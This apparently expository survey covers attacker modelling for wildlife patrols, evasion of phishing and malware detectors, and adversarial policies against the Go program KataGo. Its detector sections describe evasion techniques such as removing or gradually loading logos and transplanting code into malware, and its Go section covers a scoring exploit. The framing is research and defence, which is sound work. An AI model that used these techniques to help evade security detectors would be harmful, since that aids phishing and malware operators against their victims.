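Researchers who study wildlife poaching have run tests of this kind. They fit a model to several years of patrol records and compare its predictions with the following year's records. In some parks, they have also sent rangers out to check the predictions. A poacher's main decision is where to set wire snares, which is much easier to model than a network intrusion. The test attacker is a mathematical model of a poacher, and planners choose patrols that do well against it. Some planners fit the model to choices people made, while others assume as little as possible about the poacher and plan for the worst case.

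### A game in which the defender moves first

Both groups start from the Stackelberg security game, which planners first used to protect infrastructure such as airports. The defender commits to a random patrol schedule. The attacker observes how often patrols visit each site, though not where they will be today, and picks a site. If x is the chance of a patrol at a site, R the attacker's reward when there is no patrol and P the (negative) penalty when there is one, the site's expected value to the attacker is

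U = x · P + (1 − x) · R.

Suppose a park has one patrol team and two sites, with these payoffs:

| Site | Poacher, no patrol | Poacher, patrol | Rangers, no patrol | Rangers, patrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterhole | 9 | −1 | −9 | 1 |
| Forest edge | 4 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

If the rangers spend a share x of their days at the waterhole and the rest at the edge, a poacher expects 9 − 10x at the waterhole and 5x − 1 at the edge. The two are equal when x is two-thirds. The rangers expect 10x − 9 from an attack at the waterhole and 1 − 3x from one at the edge, so at that point an attack at the edge is much better for them. Their best schedule is to spend slightly more than two-thirds of their days at the waterhole. A poacher who always chooses best then goes to the edge, and the rangers average about −1. If they guarded the waterhole every day, the poacher could safely use the edge, and the rangers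 would average −2.

This schedule is fragile. If coverage of the waterhole fell slightly below two-thirds, the same poacher would go there, and the rangers would average −2.33. The plan relies on the poacher always picking the better of two nearly equal options.

### Poachers who sometimes choose badly

In the quantal response model, people choose better options more often, but not always. The chance that the attacker picks site t is

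q(t) = exp(λ · U(t)) / Σ exp(λ · U(s)), summed over all sites s.

When λ is zero, the attacker picks a site at random, and as λ grows, the attacker comes closer to always picking the best option. This is the formula for the mixed attacker described earlier, with β = 1/λ and a human policy that picks every site with equal probability.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, replaced the expected value with a weighted sum of what the attacker can see. They called the result subjective utility quantal response, or SUQR:

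Û(t) = w₁ · x(t) + w₂ · R(t) + w₃ · P(t), and q(t) = exp(Û(t)) / Σ exp(Û(s)).

They chose the weights under which the recorded choices of 33 people in ten games were most likely, and got −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. By these weights, raising coverage by ten percentage points deterred people as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points.

With two-thirds of patrols at the waterhole, both sites are worth the same to the poacher, so quantal response predicts an even split and the rangers average −1.67. SUQR predicts that poachers will avoid the heavier coverage and go to the edge 81 percent of the time, so the rangers average −1.26. The best schedule puts 77 percent of patrols at the waterhole against quantal response, with λ at 0.76 as in earlier experiments, and 70 percent against SUQR.

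The MATCH algorithm allows for attackers' mistakes without predicting how often people make them. It works out the attacker's best choice, then assigns patrols so that if the attacker picks a worse site, the defender loses at most β times what the attacker loses by the mistake. (This β is unrelated to the one in the mixed objective.) With β set to 1, MATCH puts 71 percent of the park's patrols at the waterhole.

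| Schedule designed for | Patrols at waterhole | Result against best chooser | Against quantal response | Against SUQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best chooser | 67% | −1.00 | −1.67 | −1.26 |
| SUQR | 70% | −1.10 | −1.47 | −1.20 |
| MATCH | 71% | −1.14 | −1.41 | −1.20 |
| Quantal response | 77% | −1.31 | −1.31 | −1.31 |

At 77 percent, the rangers do about equally badly wherever the poacher goes, so this schedule is almost the same as the maximin plan, which has the best guaranteed result. But if poachers really follow SUQR, it does worse than the plan that assumed perfect choices, so using an inaccurate model of human error can make a plan worse.

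### Fitted models against robust plans in the laboratory

Similarly, in earlier experiments, MATCH beat plans based on ordinary quantal response even after researchers re-estimated λ from plenty of data. It was therefore reasonable to ask whether modelling the attacker was worth the effort. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 547 people who played 11,102 games. In the basic game, a player saw the payoffs at eight sites and the chance of meeting one of three guards at each, then chose one site to attack. Most players were paid online workers. Another group of 27 were current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit.

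The researchers compared plans on 22 sets of payoffs and counted how often one plan gave the defender a significantly better average:

| Players and game | SUQR plan better | No clear difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 sites | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 sites | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 sites, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 sites, refitted weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

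The fitted model, SUQR, performed better, and its lead was larger when its weights had been learned from the same kind of game. The lead was smallest against the experts, for whom the researchers used weights learned from online workers. The experts chose somewhat better than the workers (λ was 0.91 against 0.77) but were far from perfect. The SUQR plan beat a plan designed for a perfect chooser in all 22 cases, and the difference was statistically significant in 19.

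MATCH, the robust method, improved when Nguyen and colleagues gave it SUQR's subjective utility function and used SUQR to tune its β. The SUQR plan was then better in five cases and worse in three. Much of SUQR's original advantage seems to have come from information about how strongly people avoid guards, which a robust method can use too. The experiment was also more likely to find differences because the researchers had picked payoffs for which the plans differed. Unlike poachers, players saw the exact chance of meeting a guard.

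### From volunteers to patrol records

An early version of PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, used SUQR. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes PAWS as combining a model that predicts poaching, a game-theoretic planner that spreads patrols over the park, and a route planner that accounts for terrain. Real patrol records soon exposed problems with SUQR's assumptions that rangers see every sign of poaching, that they know how many poachers there are, and that what poachers do in one season does not affect what they do in the next.

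Patrol records cover only part of a park. In *Adversary models account for imperfect crime data*, Gholami, Mc Carthy and colleagues (2018) estimate that rangers patrol about 60 percent of Uganda's protected areas in a given year. Even in the areas they patrol, rangers miss well-hidden snares, and they find more the further they walk. A recorded snare proves that somebody poached there, but an empty record may only mean that a ranger passed through quickly. A model that treats empty records as an absence of poaching therefore partly learns the rangers' habits.

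Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues (2016), in *CAPTURE*, tried to separate the two with a model in two layers. One layer gives the chance that poachers attack a square kilometre, based on features such as animal density, slope and distance to roads, and on patrols and earlier poaching there. The other gives the chance that rangers find the signs:

chance of a find = chance of attack × chance that rangers are there × chance that they notice.

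CAPTURE was fitted to 12 years of patrol records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda and scored by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random square where rangers found signs of poaching above a random square where they found none. Random guessing scores 0.5. For poaching of commercially valuable animals such as elephants, CAPTURE averaged 0.75 and SUQR 0.58. In simulations, patrols planned with CAPTURE also did better than maximin (worst-case) patrols and the rangers' real patrols, but the simulated poachers behaved exactly as CAPTURE predicted, so the setup favoured CAPTURE.

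The formula can fit the same patrol records with very different attack rates. If rangers find snares in 2 percent of the squares they visit, poachers might be attacking 4 percent of them and rangers noticing half the attacks, or poachers might be attacking 20 percent and rangers noticing a tenth. Kar, Ford and colleagues reported in *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (2017) that CAPTURE sometimes rated 80 percent of squares as almost certain to be attacked. They replaced it with INTERCEPT, in which five decision trees (chains of yes-or-no questions about a square) vote on whether poachers will attack. On the 2015 records, 63 percent of the squares that INTERCEPT flagged had recorded attacks, compared with 13 percent for CAPTURE, but INTERCEPT flagged only 41 percent of the attacked squares, compared with 63 percent for CAPTURE. The researchers first removed about a tenth of the test data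 because it contradicted the training data, so both models would probably do worse in real use.

Gholami and colleagues kept the ensemble idea but handled empty records differently. They trained a series of models, each of which ignored empty records from squares where rangers had walked less than some distance, and kept every find. Their method, iWare-E, reached an AUC of 0.93 on the 2016 records from Murchison Falls, another Ugandan park. A year later, *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) reported only 0.68 with a revised version for the same park and year. A likely reason is that the earlier model used data on how far rangers had walked in each square during the period it was predicting. That helps a great deal in predicting where they found snares, but nobody has this information in advance, so 0.68 is the more realistic figure for a forecast.

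### What rangers found

Kar and colleagues ran the first field test in Queen Elizabeth park. For one month, rangers patrolled two areas of about nine square kilometres each that INTERCEPT had rated as risky and that they had rarely visited. They recorded 25 signs of illegal activity, compared with a historical average of 2.3 a month in and around those areas. They found an elephant with its tusks removed, an active snare, a roll of elephant snares and ten antelope snares that had not yet been set. But 19 of the 25 signs were traces of trespassing, such as litter and ashes. Without them, the count is six, against an average of 2.1. The test had no control group, so it can't show how much of the increase came from rangers searching unfamiliar ground with special care.

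In the next test, from November 2016 to June 2017, rangers visited 27 areas of the same park without concentrating on the risky ones. They made 17 finds in the five areas that an earlier hybrid model had rated as high risk, and five finds in the 22 low-risk areas.

Xu and colleagues then took PAWS to Murchison Falls and to Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They chose blocks that rangers had seldom patrolled, sorted them into three levels of predicted risk and did not tell the rangers which was which. The table shows the share of patrolled squares in which rangers found poaching:

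| Test | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov 2017–Mar 2018 | 23 of 54 (43%) | 12 of 55 (22%) | 3 of 23 (13%) |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 (33%) | 5 of 40 (13%) | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 (32%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | no finds |

The Cambodian results are more convincing than those from Murchison Falls. In the first Srepok period, rangers covered between 2.3 and 2.8 kilometres per square at every risk level, so they had a similar chance of finding snares everywhere. At Murchison Falls, rangers walked about 5 kilometres per high-risk square and only 2 to 2.5 in the others. Per 100 kilometres walked, they made 8.6 finds in high-risk squares, 10.4 in medium-risk ones and 5.2 in low-risk ones. Xu and colleagues interpret the extra walking as a sign that rangers' own judgement agreed with the model. That may be right, but the extra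 walking could also explain part of the difference between high and medium risk, because rangers find more where they search more.

In the first month at Srepok, the park's 72 rangers, who cover an area the size of Rhode Island, removed over 1,000 snares instead of the usual two or three hundred. Most of the evidence supports the fitted models as forecasts, including in places with few records. However, the field tests compared predicted risk levels and did not test patrols planned with a fitted model against patrols planned for the worst case.

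### When poachers respond to the patrols

A risk map describes what poachers did under the old patrols. Once rangers follow the map, poachers may go elsewhere. In *Game Theory on the Ground*, Xu, Perrault and colleagues looked for this shift in Ugandan patrol records from 2010 to 2016. They estimated the chance that rangers would find signs of poaching in each square from how attractive the square was to poachers and how much rangers patrolled it in the current and previous periods. Including current patrols matters because rangers who patrol less also find less, and earlier studies had sometimes mistaken this for deterrence.

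In Queen Elizabeth park, one standard deviation more patrolling in one month reduced the odds of finding poaching the next month by about 15 percent. Over a year, the reduction was about 26 percent. But more past finds in neighbouring squares were associated with more poaching in a square, which suggests that some poachers had moved to a nearby square rather than stopped. The coefficients for Murchison Falls are almost identical to those for Queen Elizabeth, sometimes to the third decimal. That would be surprising in two such different parks, so the two sets of results probably shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

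Poachers also seem to know much less than the Stackelberg game assumes. Of 89,491 patrol observations in Queen Elizabeth park, only 111 were direct sightings of poachers. Past patrol finds deterred poachers more than past patrol walking did, which *Game Theory on the Ground* attributes to poachers noticing when their snares disappear but rarely seeing a patrol. If so, poachers learn about a new patrol schedule slowly and only where they have lost snares, so a forecast from old records may stay useful for a while after patrols change.

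### Planning for the worst within the model

To account for this uncertainty, the planner in *Stay Ahead of Poachers* lowers the value of squares where the model's predictions are uncertain. The paper reports an average gain of 30 percent in snares detected, but this figure is calculated inside the model. Every plan is scored with the same cautious formula that produced the cautious plan, so the comparison favors that plan. Caution also steers rangers away from squares they seldom visit, where the predictions are least certain, and this keeps the records thin. The paper notes that a park could instead use the same uncertainty map to send rangers to those squares on purpose.

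Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, plan for the worst case more directly. They give each uncertain quantity in the poacher model, such as the strength of deterrence, a range instead of a single value. For any values z within those ranges, a patrol plan π has a regret, the difference between the best result possible under z and the result π gives:

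regret(π, z) = r(π*(z), z) − r(π, z).

Here r is the expected wildlife left at the end, and π*(z) is the plan one would choose knowing z. The planner picks the π whose largest regret is smallest.

Minimax regret and maximin can lead to different plans. Suppose plan A leaves 90 animals if deterrence is strong and 40 if it is weak, while plan B leaves 70 and 50. B is the maximin choice because its worst result is 50 animals, compared with 40 for A. But B could leave 20 fewer animals than A, while A could leave only 10 fewer than B, so A is the minimax regret choice. Maximin compares plans only by their results in the worst case, even when no plan helps much there.

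Their algorithm, MIRROR, finds such a plan by having two learners compete. One uses reinforcement learning to find good patrols against the poacher models collected so far. The other searches the permitted ranges for the values that give those patrols the highest regret, and adds them to the collection. They repeat this until neither can improve by more than a small margin. The second learner is a restricted optimized attacker, since it can pick the most damaging poacher but only from those the modellers consider compatible with the records.

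The plan's robustness depends on those ranges and the formula behind them. MIRROR models poachers' response to patrols as a simple logistic curve, whatever values the search picks. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) replaces such formulas with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, which can fit much more complicated patterns of behaviour. The paper combines this model with game-theoretic planning and reports good results on synthetic and real poaching data. Although the diffusion model is more flexible, it still learns only from recorded poaching.

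## Phishing and malware detectors: what criminals do and what optimization finds

Security companies collect phishing pages and malicious programs by the million, whereas records of poaching are sparse. A phishing page imitates a real company's website to steal passwords or payment details. Researchers have also published many optimized attacks on detectors for these pages and programs, so what criminals do can be compared with what a search finds on similar targets.

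### Changing the numbers and changing the program

A machine-learning detector turns a program into a list of numbers, called features, and calculates a score from them. One feature might be 1 if the program can send text messages and 0 if it can't. To evade the detector, an attacker needs a malicious program whose features score as harmless.

The usual attack in research papers works on the list alone. Let x be the features of a malicious program, and let f(x) be its malicious score minus its harmless score. The attacker looks for a change δ that

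minimizes f(x + δ), with δ inside some permitted range,

and succeeds once f falls below zero. An attacker who knows the model can compute the gradient of f, which gives the effect of a small change in each feature, and then change the features that matter most.

Suppose a simple detector adds up weights and flags an Android app if the total is above zero. Sending text messages counts +2 and reading contacts +1, while a photo editor counts −2.5 and a calendar −1.5. An app that sends messages and reads contacts scores 3. Going by the weights alone, the best two changes are to add the photo editor and stop sending messages, which lowers the score to −1.5. But if the app makes its money by texting premium-rate numbers, the criminal can't remove that feature. Adding a working photo editor may also require network access, which counts +0.8. In that case, the app needs both the editor and the calendar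 to get through, with a score of −0.2.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call an attack on the list a feature-space attack and an attack with a real program a problem-space attack. Unplanned extras such as the network access are "side-effect features". An attacker can't simply work backwards from the ideal list to a program, because many programs share the same features and some lists match no program at all. The attacker has to search through changes to the program itself, and the result must meet four conditions:

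- The attacker can make the changes automatically. In some settings, that means adding code but never removing any.
- The program still does its job, which the attacker can check with automated tests.
- It looks plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It survives any cleaning that comes before the detector, such as the removal of unused code.

Earlier attacks often failed one of these conditions. One only added entries to the file in which an app declares its permissions, and a defender could undo that by looking for permissions the app never used. Pierazzi and colleagues' attack transplants working code from one program into another. In tests on 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, it evaded both a well-known detector, DREBIN, and a hardened version of it, and took a few minutes per app. They concluded that criminals could realistically sell such evasion as a service, but the tests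 don't show whether any would find it worth the effort.

### Training on attacks that could not exist

Feature-space attacks are still useful to developers if a detector trained to resist them also resists attacks with real programs. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested this on three tasks in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022). For each task, they trained a model on examples altered by an unrealistic attack that takes little compute, then measured its accuracy against a realistic attack. The realistic attacks replaced words in a sentence with synonyms, changed network traffic features to values that real traffic could have, or modified Windows program files.

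| Task | Seconds per unrealistic example | Seconds per realistic example | Did unrealistic training protect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying text | 0.15 | 0.57 to 0.70 | Partly |
| Detecting traffic from hijacked computers | 0.12 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Detecting malware | 0.002 | 45.3 | Hardly at all |

The unrealistic attacks are appealing because they are much faster. Making ten thousand altered malware files with the realistic attack would take more than five days, compared with 20 seconds for the same number of altered feature lists. But outside the traffic task, using more unrealistic examples did not close the gap.

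To explain the differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the direction in which each attack moved an example and how far it went. They measured distance as

aggressiveness = (distance from the original to the altered example) / (distance from the original to the nearest real example of the class the attacker wants).

In the text and traffic tasks, the unrealistic attacks moved examples about as far as the realistic ones did, and in similar directions. In the malware task, the unrealistic attacks moved examples much less far and in different directions, so the detector learned to resist changes that no real program would undergo. A developer could make this comparison on a small number of realistic examples, which take more resources to produce, before deciding which kind to train on.

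"Realistic" here means that the altered object could exist. The realistic attacks were automated searches for whatever fooled the model, and none imitated criminals' habits. A model could therefore pass this test while its developer still knew little about the attacks it will face. The same problem affects language models trained to resist optimized attackers.

### Pages that a commercial detector was unsure about

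To learn what criminals do, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, first checked the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI. They found no real incident that stemmed from an optimized attack of this kind. They then asked a security company for data from its deployed phishing detector.

Detectors of this type compare a screenshot of a page with stored images of well-known brands. A page that looks like PayPal's but has someone else's web address is probably phishing. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how one commercial system uses the comparison. The system treats a page as phishing if its confidence that the page imitates a brand is very high, and as harmless if that confidence is low, since the page may belong to a company whose images aren't stored.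 Pages in between go into a queue for human analysts.

In July 2022 alone, about 9,000 phishing pages left the detector in the Apruzzese study uncertain. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the vast majority were simply unlike anything in its training data. From the rest, they picked 100, and two researchers tried to work out how each page had confused the detector. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, reprint the counts:

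| Apparent trick | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changed style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined several tricks. None of these tricks requires knowledge of machine learning, and criminals have used such methods for decades.

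The evidence that criminals don't optimize is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers inferred each trick by looking at the page, and a blurry logo may be a trick or just a bad copy. They could easily have missed an optimized change too small to see. The queue is also a biased sample. In a system like the one Draganovic and colleagues describe, a well-optimized page would get a low confidence score, pass as harmless and never reach the queue. Even if the 100 pages were a random sample and the researchers could recognize every optimized page, finding none would be compatible with a true share of 3 percent. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients and that nobody can yet prove whether they do.

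Confusing this detector did not guarantee success either. PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks on AI, records that other parts of the company's system identified the phishing sites. A page that gets through also has to fool a person, which an attack on the detector alone doesn't take into account.

Two studies tested whether pages that evade detectors still fool people. Draganovic and colleagues showed pages that had got past a component of a commercial detector to 126 people who did not know the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled nearly everyone, but most people easily recognized others. Yuan and colleagues tested 470 people who had been told the topic. These participants spotted the criminals' evasive pages more often than ordinary phishing pages, so the criminals' simple tricks apparently make a page less convincing. The researchers also made their own evasive pages using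 four methods. Adding random typing errors made pages easier to spot, but the other three methods, including using a completely new background image, left them about as convincing as before.

A criminal may accept a less convincing phishing page if it gets past the detector more often. Suppose an ordinary page gets past the detector 5 percent of the time and fools 60 percent of the people who then see it, so it succeeds 3 percent of the time. A clumsier page that gets past half the time and fools only 30 percent succeeds 15 percent of the time, five times as often.

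### The wrong attackers?

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that research has concentrated on the wrong attackers. Of 1,549 papers at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning, and 78 considered only deep learning. Three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's working time. Criminals run a business and will choose the cheapest method that works, so defenders should start with the most likely threats. On this view, a defence that stops only poorly informed attackers is worth having, because most attackers are poorly informed.

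Attacks in papers also tend to target a single model, whereas criminals face a whole system. Facebook's spam filter has four layers. The first ones block attacks that arrive in bulk, including those that rely on many test queries. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few messages reach. The filter's response is delayed and draws on several layers, so a blocked attacker may not know which change caused the block. An outsider therefore can't observe the reward clearly, which makes the second formula in the opening section hard to use.

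A 2021 evasion contest illustrates the problem with counting queries. The winning team got its phishing pages past a hidden detector with 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on what they already knew about phishing.

But an attacker can optimize without gradients. *Raze to the Ground* (2023) presents a program that repeatedly changes a page's HTML, choosing each change using only the detector's output. It defeats leading phishing detectors with few queries. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses the point about gradients by describing an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, much as a software tester does with random inputs. The contest teams were doing something similar by hand. Criminals may therefore be searching for evasions even if they don't compute gradients.

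The other reply is that simple tricks are enough only until defenders block them. The records from July 2022 show what criminals chose when a blurry logo still worked, and that choice depended on the detector. If a company blocks every simple trick, the next easiest attack may be an optimized one, and that change could not be predicted from the previous year's records. Testing with optimized attacks can show in advance how much a defender would gain by blocking the simple tricks. The gain may be small if the next attack takes a criminal only a few minutes of computing.

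### How detectors age

Most of the 9,000 uncertain pages needed no trick because they were new. New malware causes the same problem for malware detectors, but the standard way of testing them hid this for years.

In that standard test, researchers shuffle a collection of programs, divide it into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat this for each part. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so shuffling puts relatives of nearly every test program into the training data. Some of those relatives appeared after the test program, so the detector trains on data it could not have had when that program was new. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) compared the standard test with a time-ordered one, using 129,728 Android apps, about a tenth of them malicious. For the time-ordered test, they trained two well-known detectors on apps from 2014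 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016.

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, all years mixed | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on later apps, tested on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The scores are F1, which combines the share of flagged apps that are malicious with the share of malicious apps the detector flags. If the two shares are equal, a score of 0.58 means that about four in ten flagged apps are not malicious and the detector misses about four in ten malicious apps.

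A high proportion of malware in the test data can hide the decline completely. When nine in ten apps were malicious in both training and testing, DREBIN scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96, even in the time-ordered test. A program that flags every app as malware would score 0.95 on such data, but only 0.18 if one in ten apps were malicious. MaMaDroid's published score of up to 0.99 came from data that was 86 percent malware.

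A red team that replays samples from the detector's own training years will get results close to the top row of the table, but customers get those in the bottom row. The decline doesn't show that criminals were adapting to the detectors, because harmless apps change too. Pendlebury and colleagues labeled an app malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it and harmless if none did, and left out the rest. Malware that every product missed was therefore labeled harmless, so these records have the same gap as the intrusion reports and the ranger patrols.

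Regular retraining helps, but an extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that detectors may still perform inconsistently over time. Some defenders add a second program that warns when new software no longer resembles the training data. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) point out that attackers can target this program too, and show that attacks designed for malware detectors affect it differently from the detectors. A tester should therefore test attacks on both programs together.

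### Evasion in 2025 and 2026

Later records show criminals still using the simple tricks of 2022, which suggests that defenders had not blocked them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest check. The researchers gave seven visual detectors the same list of brands, tested them on 451,514 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023, and examined 6,000 failures by hand. The detectors performed about 20.7 percent worse than on the curated data in their original papers. Criminals were still removing logos or changing their colours, and one page got through with "facebook" in capitals and a different typeface. Others removed the login form, which some detectors look for, or used logos that the detectors confused with harmless ones.

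Ji and colleagues then made their own changes to the logos of 110 well-known websites, some visible and some optimized. Both kinds seriously weakened logo-based detectors, and the optimized changes often worked on detectors other than the one they were made for. Optimization therefore exposed a real weakness, in addition to the simpler ones criminals were already exploiting.

Leaving out the logo still worked in *TraceScope* (2026), where existing visual detectors caught between 0 and 12 percent of phishing pages without logos. The paper's own system, which interacts with the page and combines several kinds of evidence, caught 56 percent. The trick has lasted because most harmless pages don't show a famous logo either, so a detector that treated a missing logo as suspicious would raise constant false alarms. One older detector in the Ji study caught 78 percent of phishing pages but also flagged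 93 percent of legitimate ones.

For phishing pages, the finding that simple tricks work has held up. Defenders have not blocked those tricks, so it is still unknown what criminals would do without them. For network intrusion detectors, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues in repeating that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients, but it adds no new observation of attackers.

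One recent attack had appeared neither in the records nor in the optimizers' results in the research literature. Visual detectors take a screenshot about two seconds after a page opens, but an average page needs about seven seconds to load. In *I can't recognize (yet)*, Yuan, Rado and colleagues made logos appear gradually, so that the screenshot showed only part of them. They started with phishing pages that one leading detector had caught every time. With a quarter of the logo visible, that detector and another caught none, and a third, based on a language model, caught 30 percent. In a separate test with 247 people, participants trusted 70 percent of the altered pages.

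Yuan, Rado and colleagues found this attack without optimization, by noticing that detectors take the screenshot too early. They reviewed 24 earlier papers on visual phishing detection and found none that had tested for this. Earlier optimizers searched for changes to a finished picture of the page, so they would not have found the attack with more computing time. Researchers who had worked with a security company on an earlier study told the team that the company faces similar problems in practice, although a slow connection can cause such problems without any criminal intent.

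Email gives some reason to doubt that criminals will stay unsophisticated. In *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) studied messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months, and report that sophisticated evasion is becoming more common. Their sample consists of messages that recipients recognized and reported, so the most convincing ones are probably missing.

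AI most directly affects the argument about cost. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a comment that the main expense is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious marks in common, and that the optimization itself is cheap. AI agents can now do much of this programming, so both simple variation and automated search should be cheaper for criminals who use them than in 2022. The first effect may well be more of the same tricks, since making a thousand different pages without logos would cost little more than making one. A larger supply of new pages and programs would also make detectors go out of date faster. The large collections described here are too old to show either effect, because Ji and colleagues' phishing pages end in July 2023 and the *TESSERACT* apps in 2016.

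## Go: a winning attack that human game records did not suggest

Every game of the board game Go ends in a win or a loss under fixed rules, which avoids the ambiguity of phishing tests, where it is often unclear whether a page beat a detector by design or by luck. Human game records are plentiful and go back centuries, and professionals and enthusiasts have practised against KataGo, the strongest public Go program, since its release in 2019. KataGo plays far better than any person, so general weakness can't explain its losses.

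In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board wins.

### Training against a frozen copy

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. Its only moves in a game were to place a stone or pass, like any player. It could also submit any position to KataGo's neural network and read the output, but it had no access to the numbers inside the network.

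KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. The attacker started from a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker trained only on its own moves because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than copy it.

Both programs search before they move, trying out possible moves and replies and estimating who would win. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies with its own network, but the attacker's search used KataGo's network instead. These predictions were imperfect because KataGo also searches before replying. A more accurate version ran KataGo's search for every predicted reply, which multiplied the computation by the size of that search.

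A program that loses every game learns slowly, so the attacker first trained against early, weak versions of KataGo. It moved on to a stronger version once it won half its games, a threshold later raised to three-quarters. Finally, it faced the newest version, which used more and more search as training continued.

The first successful attack exploited the scoring. A game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo passed too early, and the attacker then passed and won, because a few of the attacker's stray stones stopped KataGo's territory from counting under the computer rules. Two human players would have agreed to remove those stones before scoring. KataGo had trained under these rules, and Wang and colleagues had switched off its options for human-style play, which counts against some readers' suspicion that it was following human conventions. When the researchers then barred KataGo from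 passing while the result was still open, the attack lost every game.

Repeating the training against the patched program produced a much stronger attack, which also worked without the patch:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Without search, KataGo is about as good as a weak professional. At 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best human players. Because the last row covers only 50 games, the true win rate there could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent. More search seems to help KataGo, but examining ten million positions takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

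Training the attacker took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 2,223 days. Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) revised the estimate to 10 percent. An attacker with about half as much training already won 94 percent of games against the patched program at 4,096 positions.

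### A ring of stones

The attacker first places a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it, and the attacker lures KataGo into joining the surrounding stones into a closed ring. Over the next hundred or so moves, the attacker encloses the ring from outside. The ring then has enemy stones on both sides and is running out of empty points. KataGo could usually save it by capturing the small group inside. Wang and colleagues think even someone who had played for a few months might find that move, but KataGo plays elsewhere and loses the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

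David Wu, KataGo's main developer, suspects that the network passes information from stone to stone and doesn't detect when that information has gone all the way around the ring. If so, the network counts the same empty points several times and rates the ring as very safe. This explanation is unconfirmed, but the ring clearly affects the estimate. In one small-board position that Tseng and colleagues built, a similar program gave the losing side an 80 percent chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 2 percent.

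### What strong players' games leave out

An attacker that imitated strong human players would play good moves and lose, because even the best players almost never beat these programs. The ring attack begins with poor moves. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 percent before move ten. Large rings are also rare in normal play, so neither human games nor KataGo's games against itself contained many examples to learn from. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) describes a related problem in simpler games such as Connect Four, where a program that learns from its own games also trains on its early mistakes.

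Rewarding an imitator for winning would not easily have fixed this. Suppose the attack needs 20 moves that a strong player would each make 1 percent of the time. The whole sequence then has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ under human play. In the mixed objective from the opening section, with a win worth 1 and β at 0.02, the reward multiplies that probability by about 5 × 10²¹, so the attack still practically never happens. With β at 0.01, the factor is about 3 × 10⁴³ and the attacker uses almost nothing else, so hardly any value of β makes it play like a person and sometimes build a ring.

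The attacker is a poor player. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and in over 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about a novice's level. In those games its search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than a person's, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped much.

### A person learns the attack

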